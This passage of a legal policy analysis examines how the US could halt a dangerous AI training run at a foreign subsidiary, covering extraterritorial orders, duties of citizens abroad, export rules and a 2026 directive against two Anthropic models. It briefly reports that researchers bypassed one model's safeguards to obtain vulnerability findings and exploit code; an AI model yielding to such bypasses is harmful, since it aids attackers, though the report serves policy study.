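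Neither would guarantee immunity. Judges weigh the interests of both states, and in an emergency an American judge would probably give great weight to national security. The Commerce Department can also withhold chips from a company without first overcoming its defence in court, as it withheld exports from Dresser France.

### Would an AI emergency be different?

A host state that complies with a foreign embargo gives up trade for another country's foreign policy. In contrast, Britain would have its own reasons to stop a dangerous training run in London, which might harm Londoners before anyone in Washington. Its authorities also have undisputed jurisdiction there. The best American response to a run at a British subsidiary may therefore be to call the British government and share the evidence before sending any order to the parent company.

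The pipeline dispute shows that allies may defy an order even when they share its aim. America's allies joined it in condemning martial law in Poland but still defied the embargo. They distrusted Washington partly because its main concern had moved, according to Perlow, from Poland to restricting Soviet earnings and so putting pressure on the Soviet military budget. A host state could likewise suspect that a safety order was meant to preserve an American lead in AI, especially if similar runs continued in California.

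The host might also want the model for itself. The Dutch minister intervened at Nexperia to keep production and technical knowledge available to Europe in an emergency. A government that depends on foreign AI would have at least as strong a reason to keep access to an advanced model. It could agree to pause the training run but refuse to let an American parent lock the weights.

These motives make AI disputes harder to predict than trade disputes, but they also give governments more to bargain over. The United States could offer to let British experts test the model, or promise not to resume the run at home as long as Britain kept it stopped. Such a deal would have to be reached faster than the pipeline settlement, which took almost five months, a tolerable delay in a dispute over compressors.

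### A British refusal

Suppose British ministers reject the American evidence and direct the example group's UK subsidiary not to obey the example order. The 1980 act applies more easily to a ban on exporting technical help than to an order to stop computers in London, because the ban plainly regulates international trade. The subsidiary could challenge the direction in court, but its directors would be unlikely to defy it in the meantime.

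The parent could still act in the United States by stopping its own staff from helping, closing the subsidiary's access to American computers and withholding money. British criminal penalties under the act would not apply to an American company for what it did in California. If the run depended on any of this support, it might stop within hours. It could continue if the subsidiary had its own computing power, staff and funds.

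If the parent had cut off this support, it would have a good defence against an American duty to take all reasonable steps. Under a rule modelled on the Iran sanctions, it would have to plead compulsion, and prosecutors or Treasury officials could cite *Brodie* and ask whether Britain had required the subsidiary to keep training. The US government might collect a fine in Delaware without stopping the training in London.

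## Citizens who work for AI developers abroad

If British ministers forbid a subsidiary to obey an American order, the US government can still give orders to the subsidiary's American employees. The leading case on what citizens owe their government while living abroad is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to France in 1924. Prosecutors wanted his testimony in a trial arising from the Teapot Dome scandal, which concerned bribes for leases on government oil fields. Under a 1926 statute, American consuls delivered two subpoenas to him in France, along with money for the journey home. He did not return, and a court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each subpoena, to be paid from property it had seized in the United States.

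Chief Justice Hughes upheld both fines, reasoning that Blackmer "continued to owe allegiance to the United States" and had to obey any law that Congress had applied to citizens abroad. In his view, this raised no question of international law because the dispute was between a government and its own citizen, and a consul did not infringe any French right by handing over a notice. He added that the United States could require a citizen to come home "whenever the public interest requires it" and could penalize a refusal.

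All the enforcement took place in the United States, and it worked only because Blackmer had left property there. He did not return until 1949.

Courts can still summon Americans from abroad to testify or produce documents. If a witness ignores the summons, 28 USC 1784 allows the court to seize the witness's American property. The maximum fine is still the $100,000 that Congress set in 1926, which would do little to deter a senior AI researcher with valuable shares. A subpoena could make an American engineer in London testify to a grand jury about a training run, but it would not stop the run.

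### The ban on "support"

The closest thing in current US law to a ban on technical help by Americans abroad is section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR). Citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they live, even if they hold a second passport. A British engineer with neither status is a US person only while in the United States.

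Without a licence, a US person may not "support" work on any of the following:

- nuclear explosives, except in a short list of exempt countries
- missiles in certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, outside a group of cooperating countries
- military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries

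"Support" includes shipping foreign goods to such a project or helping someone ship them. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the project, so someone can break the law by doing an ordinary job. Because this control depends on the person and not the item, BIS can use it to restrict work that involves no American goods or technology.

BIS can also tell a particular person that an activity needs a licence because it could involve such support. Officials may do this orally, as long as a signed notice follows within two working days. In an emergency, they could warn an engineer in London by telephone much faster than they could work through two boards of directors.

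They could do so only if the work might serve one of the listed purposes. The rule does not cover an American who helps train a general-purpose model in London, however capable the model is. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed to extend the ban to work for foreign militaries, military production and intelligence agencies. The regulation in force in August 2026 did not include these additions, which would not have covered work for a purely commercial developer anyway.

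### Chip engineers in China

On 7 October 2022 BIS used section 744.6 against a civilian industry. It told US persons that they needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China.

Companies reacted within days. Naura, a Chinese chip equipment maker, told its American employees to stop research work immediately, according to *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022). The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its staff in the United States to stop all dealings with Chinese customers. The Chinese memory chip maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*.

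It is unclear how many people lost their jobs. Gordon cites Nikkei Asia's figure of hundreds of executives and professionals whom the rule could affect. The Wall Street Journal searched company filings and websites and found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Both figures count people at risk, whether or not they left. According to Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, several of the executives had worked in the US chip industry and become citizens before returning to China.

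The rule was also narrower than many people thought. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) rejected the claim that every US person in China's chip industry had to resign. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS wrote its own narrower guidance into the regulation a year later to avoid "unintended impacts". The chip provisions now apply to US persons who authorize shipments, deliver items or service them, and exclude clerical work.

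BIS also exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed allied and partner countries, including Britain and Singapore. The exemption does not apply if a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the employer.

The episode suggests that a broad, unclear ban can remove staff very quickly, because nobody wants to be the test case. But much of the effect came from the engineers' employers. Naura and YMTC, which both had reason to fear losing American supplies, told their staff to stop working or leave. A developer that already had its chips and wanted to finish a training run might tell its American staff to stay.

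### BIS's statement on training AI models

BIS applied the same rule to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* of 13 May 2025. It warned US persons that they may need a licence for any work they know may help train AI models for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies only if they also know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

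An American who helps a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant can therefore usually continue. Someone training a general-purpose model faces more legal risk, because a military intelligence agency could later become a customer. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will arise, and BIS has warned exporters not to "self-blind".

The statement is not a regulation, but according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. An engineer who has read it will find it harder to claim ignorance. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if they had not violated the EAR.

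The statement probably still represents BIS's position. It interprets general controls that predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal of most of that rule in November 2026 did not remove the statement's legal basis. The data centre control that BIS introduced at the same time applies to people who export, re-export or transfer chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. An American who only writes training code would still have to check section 744.6.

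### Rules for nuclear engineers and chemists

The US government has regulated experts' work abroad for much longer in the nuclear industry. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people subject to US jurisdiction need the Energy Secretary's permission to take part, even indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" abroad, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The Energy Department's regulations, 10 CFR part 810, give general permission for most civilian work in a list of trusted countries, including Britain. Work elsewhere needs a specific licence, and so does sensitive work, such as enrichment, in any country. Published information and fundamental research are exempt.

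Prosecutions are rare. In 2016 the Justice Department brought the first, against Allen Ho, a naturalized American engineer who had recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company. Ho pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence.

A similar system for AI would suit a government that trusts its allies with ordinary work but wants a say over the most dangerous projects. Congress would have to pass a statute and find an equivalent of special nuclear material. It could use the amount of computation in a training run, as the outbound investment rule does. Plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1954, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so officials would have to revise the threshold often. They would also have to decide on applications much faster than the Energy Department, which has often taken more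 than a year to issue specific licences.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers citizens abroad by treaty instead. Each member state must criminalize the activities the convention bans, including helping anyone else to make chemical weapons, and must extend that criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. The duty to cover nationals abroad applies only to "natural persons", so the negotiators avoided deciding which state a company belongs to.

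The United States and Britain have both passed laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention that apply to their citizens abroad. An American chemist who made nerve gas in London would break British law because of the location and American law because of nationality. Neither government would have a reason to protect the chemist from the other. A similar treaty on AI would largely remove the conflict between home and host states.

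Before a treaty could ban dangerous AI training runs, governments would have to agree on which runs to ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and inspectors can often tell from the type and quantity of a chemical whether the stated purpose is plausible. But a dangerous training run may use the same chips and much the same code as a harmless one, so the treaty would need a technical threshold or an international body that could declare a particular run illegal. The chemical convention took more than a decade to negotiate, so for several years a national statute like the Atomic Energy Act would be the only realistic option.

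### What the constitution allows

Forbidding a citizen to do certain work abroad raises the fewest constitutional problems. Technical help often consists of speech, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about lawful activities. The Court stressed that people could still speak independently of the groups and did not extend the ruling to domestic organizations. An order against helping with one named training run in London would therefore be fairly safe from constitutional challenge, though an order against discussing a whole field of research would probably fail.

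American courts can also compel citizens abroad to testify, as Blackmer's case showed. Witnesses may refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate them in an American court, unless prosecutors give them immunity. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that they may not refuse merely because they fear prosecution abroad. An American engineer might therefore have to reveal something that British law requires them to keep secret.

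Chief Justice Hughes's remarks in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) would support a law that recalled engineers from abroad, but the existing statute only lets courts summon witnesses. The State Department could also put pressure on engineers by revoking their passports. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the department revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer living in West Germany who was exposing American agents. An engineer in London whose passport was revoked would find it hard to travel but could still go to work there.

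Compelling someone to work is much harder. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for duties that citizens owe the state, including military service and, in *Butler v. Perry* (1916), six days a year of road repairs in Florida. A court might accept an order to enter a password or run a shutdown command, which takes only minutes. It probably wouldn't let officials force an engineer to spend months repairing a model. Congress could try to draft AI specialists, as it drafted doctors from 1950, but the government has had no general power to draft anyone since 1973.

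An order to write new software could also count as compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its engineers to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before any appeals court could rule.

### China's travel controls

China also claims authority over its citizens abroad, who remain subject to its criminal code. For AI staff, though, the government appears to rely more on deciding who may leave the country.

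In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports. By May 2026, according to further press reports, AI staff at private firms needed approval to travel abroad and some no longer held their own passports. The reports about passports and travel approval rely on anonymous sources, so it is uncertain how many people the controls affect, or whether officials or employers decide who is covered.

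Such controls have a public legal basis in China's 2012 exit and entry law, which lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if officials decide that their departure may endanger national security. The exit bans on the founders of Manus show that the government is willing to stop people in the AI industry from leaving. Order 837 separately restricts companies that send technical staff abroad with controlled technology.

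Exit controls avoid most of the difficulties of regulating people abroad. Chinese border officers do not have to find out what an engineer does in London or ask Britain to extradite anyone. But the controls do not restrict Chinese researchers who already live abroad, and they give them a good reason not to visit home. The US government could not easily adopt similar controls, because the Supreme Court has treated travel abroad as a constitutional liberty since *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), although *Agee* shows that national security can outweigh it.

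### Detection and extradition

Technical help from an engineer is harder to detect than a shipment of chips, because the engineer can give it in a chat message or over lunch. BIS's recent large cases concerned companies that left records of what they shipped. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bosch paid about $36 million after reporting itself, but an engineer has little reason to report a conversation.

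BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year and began hiring agents and overseas officers. For 2027 it has requested another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team. Those agents would still need British consent to search an office in London. They could learn more from the American parent company's records. If the British engineers use the group's chat system and code repository, prosecutors can subpoena the parent for the logs.

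Even with good evidence, prosecutors may be unable to bring the engineer to the United States. Under the extradition treaty with Britain, the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. If it took place outside the United States, British law must normally also punish similar conduct outside Britain. British judges can also refuse extradition if much of the conduct took place in Britain and a trial elsewhere would not be in the interests of justice.

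Prosecutors sometimes get around these limits with a different charge. In 2008 the House of Lords blocked the extradition of Ian Norris, a British executive, to the United States for price-fixing, because it had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Britain extradited him two years later on charges of obstructing the American investigation. An engineer who deleted messages about a training run could also risk extradition for obstruction.

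For most Americans abroad, the threat of arrest on their next visit home may matter more than extradition. That threat is strongest for people with parents, children or a house in the United States, and weak for someone who emigrated long ago.

### Dual nationals and people who give up citizenship

Some Americans at a foreign developer will also be citizens of the host state. Each state may treat a dual national as its own, so neither has to defer to the other. In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of an American-Japanese dual national who had abused American prisoners of war in Japan. Japan had not required the cruelty, so the ruling does not rule out a defense of real compulsion by the other country. A British-American engineer could try this defense if Britain ordered the engineer to keep working, but probably not if Britain merely allowed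 it.

Citizens can also end nationality-based US jurisdiction over them by renouncing their citizenship. They must take an oath before a US consular officer abroad, and getting an appointment can take months. Renunciation does not excuse earlier offences, and wealthy people may owe tax on the increase in value of their shares. An engineer with no other nationality would become stateless. Permanent residents can give up their status more easily, by submitting a form.

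Few people would manage to renounce their citizenship during a training run that lasts weeks, but a permanent ban would give them time. The Chinese equipment maker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen in earlier annual reports and as Chinese in its report for 2024. Once an expert renounces, American nationality rules no longer cover their future work abroad. The US government could try to prevent such losses by making renunciation harder, but this would also trap people who have ordinary reasons to give up their citizenship.

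### The 60 US persons in the UK subsidiary

Section 744.6 would not normally stop the example group's 60 US persons in Britain from helping with the training run. It would apply if they knew that the model was meant for designing biological weapons, because its ban on supporting such weapons covers every country. To stop them from working on a general-purpose model, the government would need an order under IEEPA, and the engineers could argue that some of their advice falls within that statute's exemption for information. The order would also restrict Americans at a company in an allied country, the kind of employee BIS exempted from its chip rules.

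Britain would struggle to make the 60 Americans keep working. A direction under the Protection of Trading Interests Act would probably bind the subsidiary but not its ordinary employees, because they do not carry on a business. British courts also cannot force employees to work. The Americans could therefore obey the US order by staying at home, at the risk of losing their jobs. If the subsidiary suspended everyone with a US passport, those employees might claim nationality discrimination under British law, and a foreign order would not automatically excuse the company.

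The other 140 employees could carry on. Losing 30% of the staff might stop the run if the 60 include the only people who can repair it after a failure, but a run that is going well may need just a few engineers on call. The order should also let the Americans help with a shutdown, because under a complete ban on technical help, an American engineer who knew how to stop the run safely could not lawfully tell a British colleague how to do it.

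## Researchers who are not citizens

A British engineer who works in London for a British company owes the United States no allegiance, even if an American parent owns the company. An Indian colleague in the same office must obey British law because they both work in Britain, and perhaps some Indian laws because of nationality. Neither location nor nationality gives the US government authority over either engineer. If they keep a training run going after their American colleagues have stopped, they break no rule that depends on US citizenship, so the government would need another basis for jurisdiction over them.

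### How many AI researchers are foreign nationals

Foreign researchers are common even in the American offices of American developers. *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses 2022 data to show that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. China was the most common place of origin, followed by India and Britain. The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

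Birthplace is a poor guide to legal status, because many immigrants become permanent residents or citizens and are then no longer foreign nationals under export control rules. Figures on degrees are a better guide, although some graduates leave the country and others change their status. Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, and *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earn more than half of the master's degrees. Leading developers do not appear to publish the citizenship of their staff, so the example group's figure of 35% is a plausible guess.

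### The Hoskins case

Prosecutors can charge people who help others commit a crime as conspirators or accomplices, but this often does not work against foreigners abroad. For example, the US government might be unable to prosecute a British engineer for helping an American break an order. *United States v. Hoskins* shows why. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled on the case in 2018 and again in 2022.

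Lawrence Hoskins was a British executive who worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. Prosecutors accused him of approving payments to two consultants who would bribe Indonesian officials, so that Alstom's subsidiary in Connecticut could win a $118 million power station contract. The American law against foreign bribery covers US citizens and companies, companies listed in the United States, the officers, employees and agents of both, and people who act on US territory. Hoskins did not travel to the United States during the scheme.

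In 2018 the court held that prosecutors could not use conspiracy or accomplice charges to convict a foreigner who belonged to none of these groups. The judges reasoned that Congress had chosen carefully whom the law would cover, and that the presumption against applying US law abroad supported the same reading. Prosecutors could still try to prove that Hoskins was an agent of the Connecticut subsidiary. A jury found in 2019 that he was, but the trial judge set the bribery convictions aside for lack of evidence, and in 2022 the appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Hoskins had worked closely with the subsidiary, but it did not control him and could not fire him. His money laundering convictions stood.

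The British staff of an American developer may be easier to present as agents than Hoskins was, since some of them take daily instructions from managers in California. But the argument is harder to make in the case that matters, where the parent has told them to stop and they carry on, because they are then no longer acting on its behalf.

*Hoskins* interprets only one bribery statute and does not bind courts in California, and a federal judge in Chicago declined to follow it in 2019. Prosecutors can also use IEEPA's ban on causing someone else's violation. In 2020 the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Turkish banker, for conspiring to make American banks process payments for Iran. A British engineer who persuaded an American colleague to give forbidden help could face a similar charge. Prosecutors would have very little basis for charging an engineer who worked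 only with other foreigners, on computers outside the United States.

### Presence and visas

The US government has full authority over everyone in the United States, so a researcher's lack of citizenship does not limit its jurisdiction there. A French engineer in San Francisco is a US person under most sanctions and export rules, and also a foreign national for the purposes of export control. The government can therefore forbid the engineer to help with a training run, as it can forbid an American, and can separately forbid the employer to share controlled technology with the engineer.

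Visitors come under the same authority. American officials arrested Hoskins in the US Virgin Islands in 2014 and Atilla in New York in 2017. Foreign researchers can usually stay out of the United States more easily than Americans can, although a friendly third country might extradite them.

The government can also use visas. The president may suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whose arrival would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States", and the Supreme Court read this power broadly in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). In 2020 President Trump used it against Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military technology programme. The State Department can revoke individual visas. Many foreign researchers have a visa tied to one employer. If they lose that job, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their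 status or leave.

Visa threats work best on people who are already in California and want to stay, and have no effect on someone in London with no plans to move. Carrying out a threat may also give another country the researcher's expertise. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Milder pressure has drawbacks too. In a 2021 survey described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

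### What an employer can do

An employer can act against foreign staff without any claim to their allegiance. If the engineers in London use the group's code repository and computing accounts, the parent can cut off their access from California within minutes. The subsidiary can suspend them on full pay almost as quickly. Dismissal is slower in Britain, where an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. A dismissed engineer may also take the same skills to a competitor.

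All of this depends on the employer's willingness to obey, and on whether the staff need the parent's systems.

Employers can also exclude more people than export rules require. American law protects refugees and people with asylum from discrimination based on their citizenship status, and export rules treat them like permanent residents. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX for discouraging them from applying, after the company said that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in 2025. A developer that received an emergency order about "foreigners" might easily make the same mistake.

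### Deemed exports

The US government's most specific tool for foreign staff is the deemed export rule. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. A conversation or a look at a design can count as a release if it reveals the technology.

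Under the regulation discussed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the country that counts is a person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Birthplace is irrelevant, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. So does a Chinese citizen who has since obtained permanent residency in Canada, despite still having a Chinese passport.

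The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter and take account of every citizenship a person has held. The civilian rule is simpler for employers and does not restrict people for life because of where they grew up. Its weakness is that a foreign intelligence service can still pressure someone's relatives after that person has changed citizenship.

Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the researcher's country. It might need a licence to explain something to a Chinese colleague but not to a British one. Companies that sponsor foreign researchers for the main work visas must state on the application whether they need such a licence. The equivalent abroad is called a deemed re-export. If a British company shares controlled American technology with an Indian employee in London, the EAR treat this as sending the technology to India.

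Published information and most fundamental research are exempt from US export controls, and much AI know-how can be shared with nationals of most countries without a licence. In June 2026 BIS was also not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so an official who wanted to stop foreign nationals from accessing a particular model had to use other means.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

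That route was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that a certain export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying particular Chinese chip customers. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

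Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

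At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

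The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed the decision but said it would obey. Its other models stayed available.

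Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

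The controls were lifted in two stages. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees without a licence. He also exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Neither exemption covered Fable 5, although it is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards.

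On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had trained an extra safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on releases of future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

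### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that people who use a model over the internet receive its answers but not the model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had taken this view of remote computing since 2009. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

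*Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. The rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source. It is therefore hard to see why access to a model should count as a deemed export just because a user might learn about the model from its answers.

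The government can reply that a model's answers may be enough. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The government could also argue, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology, because the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones.

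The government's case is much stronger for Anthropic's own researchers, because some of them handle the weights directly, and a person with the weights has the technology by any definition. The directive was therefore easiest to justify for a few foreign employees, but nearly everyone it affected was a customer, for whom the case was weakest.

Section 744.22, one of the two cited provisions, concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the licence requirement also applied to a Canadian lawyer and a British nurse. The other, section 4817, expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence, which helps the government's case, but it deals with technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process in *Recent Application of Export Administration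 Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters, unlike decisions on licence applications, did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). His answer describes BIS's usual practice with such letters but does not explain how the models came to count as an emerging technology under section 4817.

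### The government's reasons and the lawsuit

Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models for cyberattacks. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler told the House committee that BIS had acted on the government's own assessment of the risk.

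Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Its later tests supported this, since every model it tried, including some much smaller ones, could reproduce the demonstration of an attack. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but by its own account, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence so far does not explain why this model needed worldwide controls when comparable ones did not. Officials may have had secret evidence, and with only hours to decide, they could reasonably have chosen to be cautious.

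In Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, the policy researcher Alasdair Phillips-Robins objected that export rules are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". He thought the government should instead ask Congress for a law about dangerous models. His objection is sound in principle, but a government that believes it has found a cyberweapon and must act quickly will use existing law.

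Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that it went beyond the export control statute and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the models were informational material, which IEEPA protects.

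Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the case because there is no longer a requirement to cancel. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) in response. In that case, the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because officials had failed to show that he would stay off it. Lutnick's express right to reimpose the controls would help Legion make the same argument. Unless a court decides whether such a letter is lawful, the next developer to receive one will know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

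It will know more about how willing the government is to send one. Kessler told the committee that companies now understood BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day of the first exemptions, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing without a law.

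### Keeping people out and making them stop

The directive required Anthropic to deny people access to two finished models based on their nationality. It did not order foreign researchers to stop working or impose any other duty on them. It bound an American company, which is why it took effect within hours. American employees could keep using the models, and Anthropic could have kept training new ones.

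An order of this kind can damage a training run by removing staff, in ways that are hard to predict. The run might fail without its foreign engineers, or continue with fewer people watching it. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff removed that obstacle for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

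The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities. If it had, it could have left the models on for Americans. During the dispute it changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this data, which HSF Kramer takes as a step towards complying. Other companies may need the same information, since a bank that builds Fable into its internal software could give its own foreign employees access without noticing. Once developers and customers have these records, the government will be able to exclude foreigners with much less disruption to Americans, and may do so more readily.

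### The example group's foreign staff

The US government can restrict the 350 foreign nationals in the United States in two ways. It can order them to stop helping with the run because they are on US territory, provided that a statute such as IEEPA supports the order. It can also require the Delaware parent to get a licence before giving them controlled technology. The licence requirement would remove up to 35% of the parent's US-based workforce from the project, but the other 650 employees could continue the run, and the 350 would still remember what they had already learned.

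The United States has no authority, by nationality or territory, over the 140 staff in Britain who are not US persons. A letter like Lutnick's, which covered every foreign destination, would forbid the parent to send the model to them or to the 60 US persons in the same office. But staff who keep using weights and code already on their own machines are not exporting anything, so the EAR would give BIS little to enforce. The parent could lock the 140 out of its systems, and some might stop work rather than risk arrest on a later trip to the United States. If they had their own computers and wanted to finish the run, only Britain could order them to stop.

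## Model weights stored abroad

If an American parent company locks British engineers out of its systems, they can continue a training run only if they have a copy of the weights that they can open themselves. A home state without authority over the engineers may therefore focus on controlling the weights file. It first has to establish how the law classifies the file, and then find someone under its jurisdiction who can lock it.

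### What a weight file is in law

Model weights have no settled legal category. The same file can count as property, a trade secret, controlled technology or plain information, and each classification gives the home state different powers.

Private law does not readily treat files as property. In the English case *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who read an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property. In December 2025 Parliament confirmed that some digital assets can be property even if they fit neither of the traditional categories of property. But the Law Commission, which proposed the reform, mainly had crypto-tokens in mind and thought ordinary files would usually fall outside it, since copying a file does not deprive its owner of it. American courts are somewhat more willing to treat files as property. In *Thyroff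 v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that the owner of electronic records can sue a company that wrongfully keeps them, just as if they were on paper.

This debate doesn't arise under US sanctions law, because Treasury regulations under IEEPA define property to include almost every kind of intangible thing. The president can therefore freeze weights in which a foreign national has an interest. A freeze forbids everyone under US jurisdiction to use, sell or move the property, which is the closest the law comes to blocking access. But it doesn't change the file itself, so a person outside US jurisdiction who can open the file may continue to use it.

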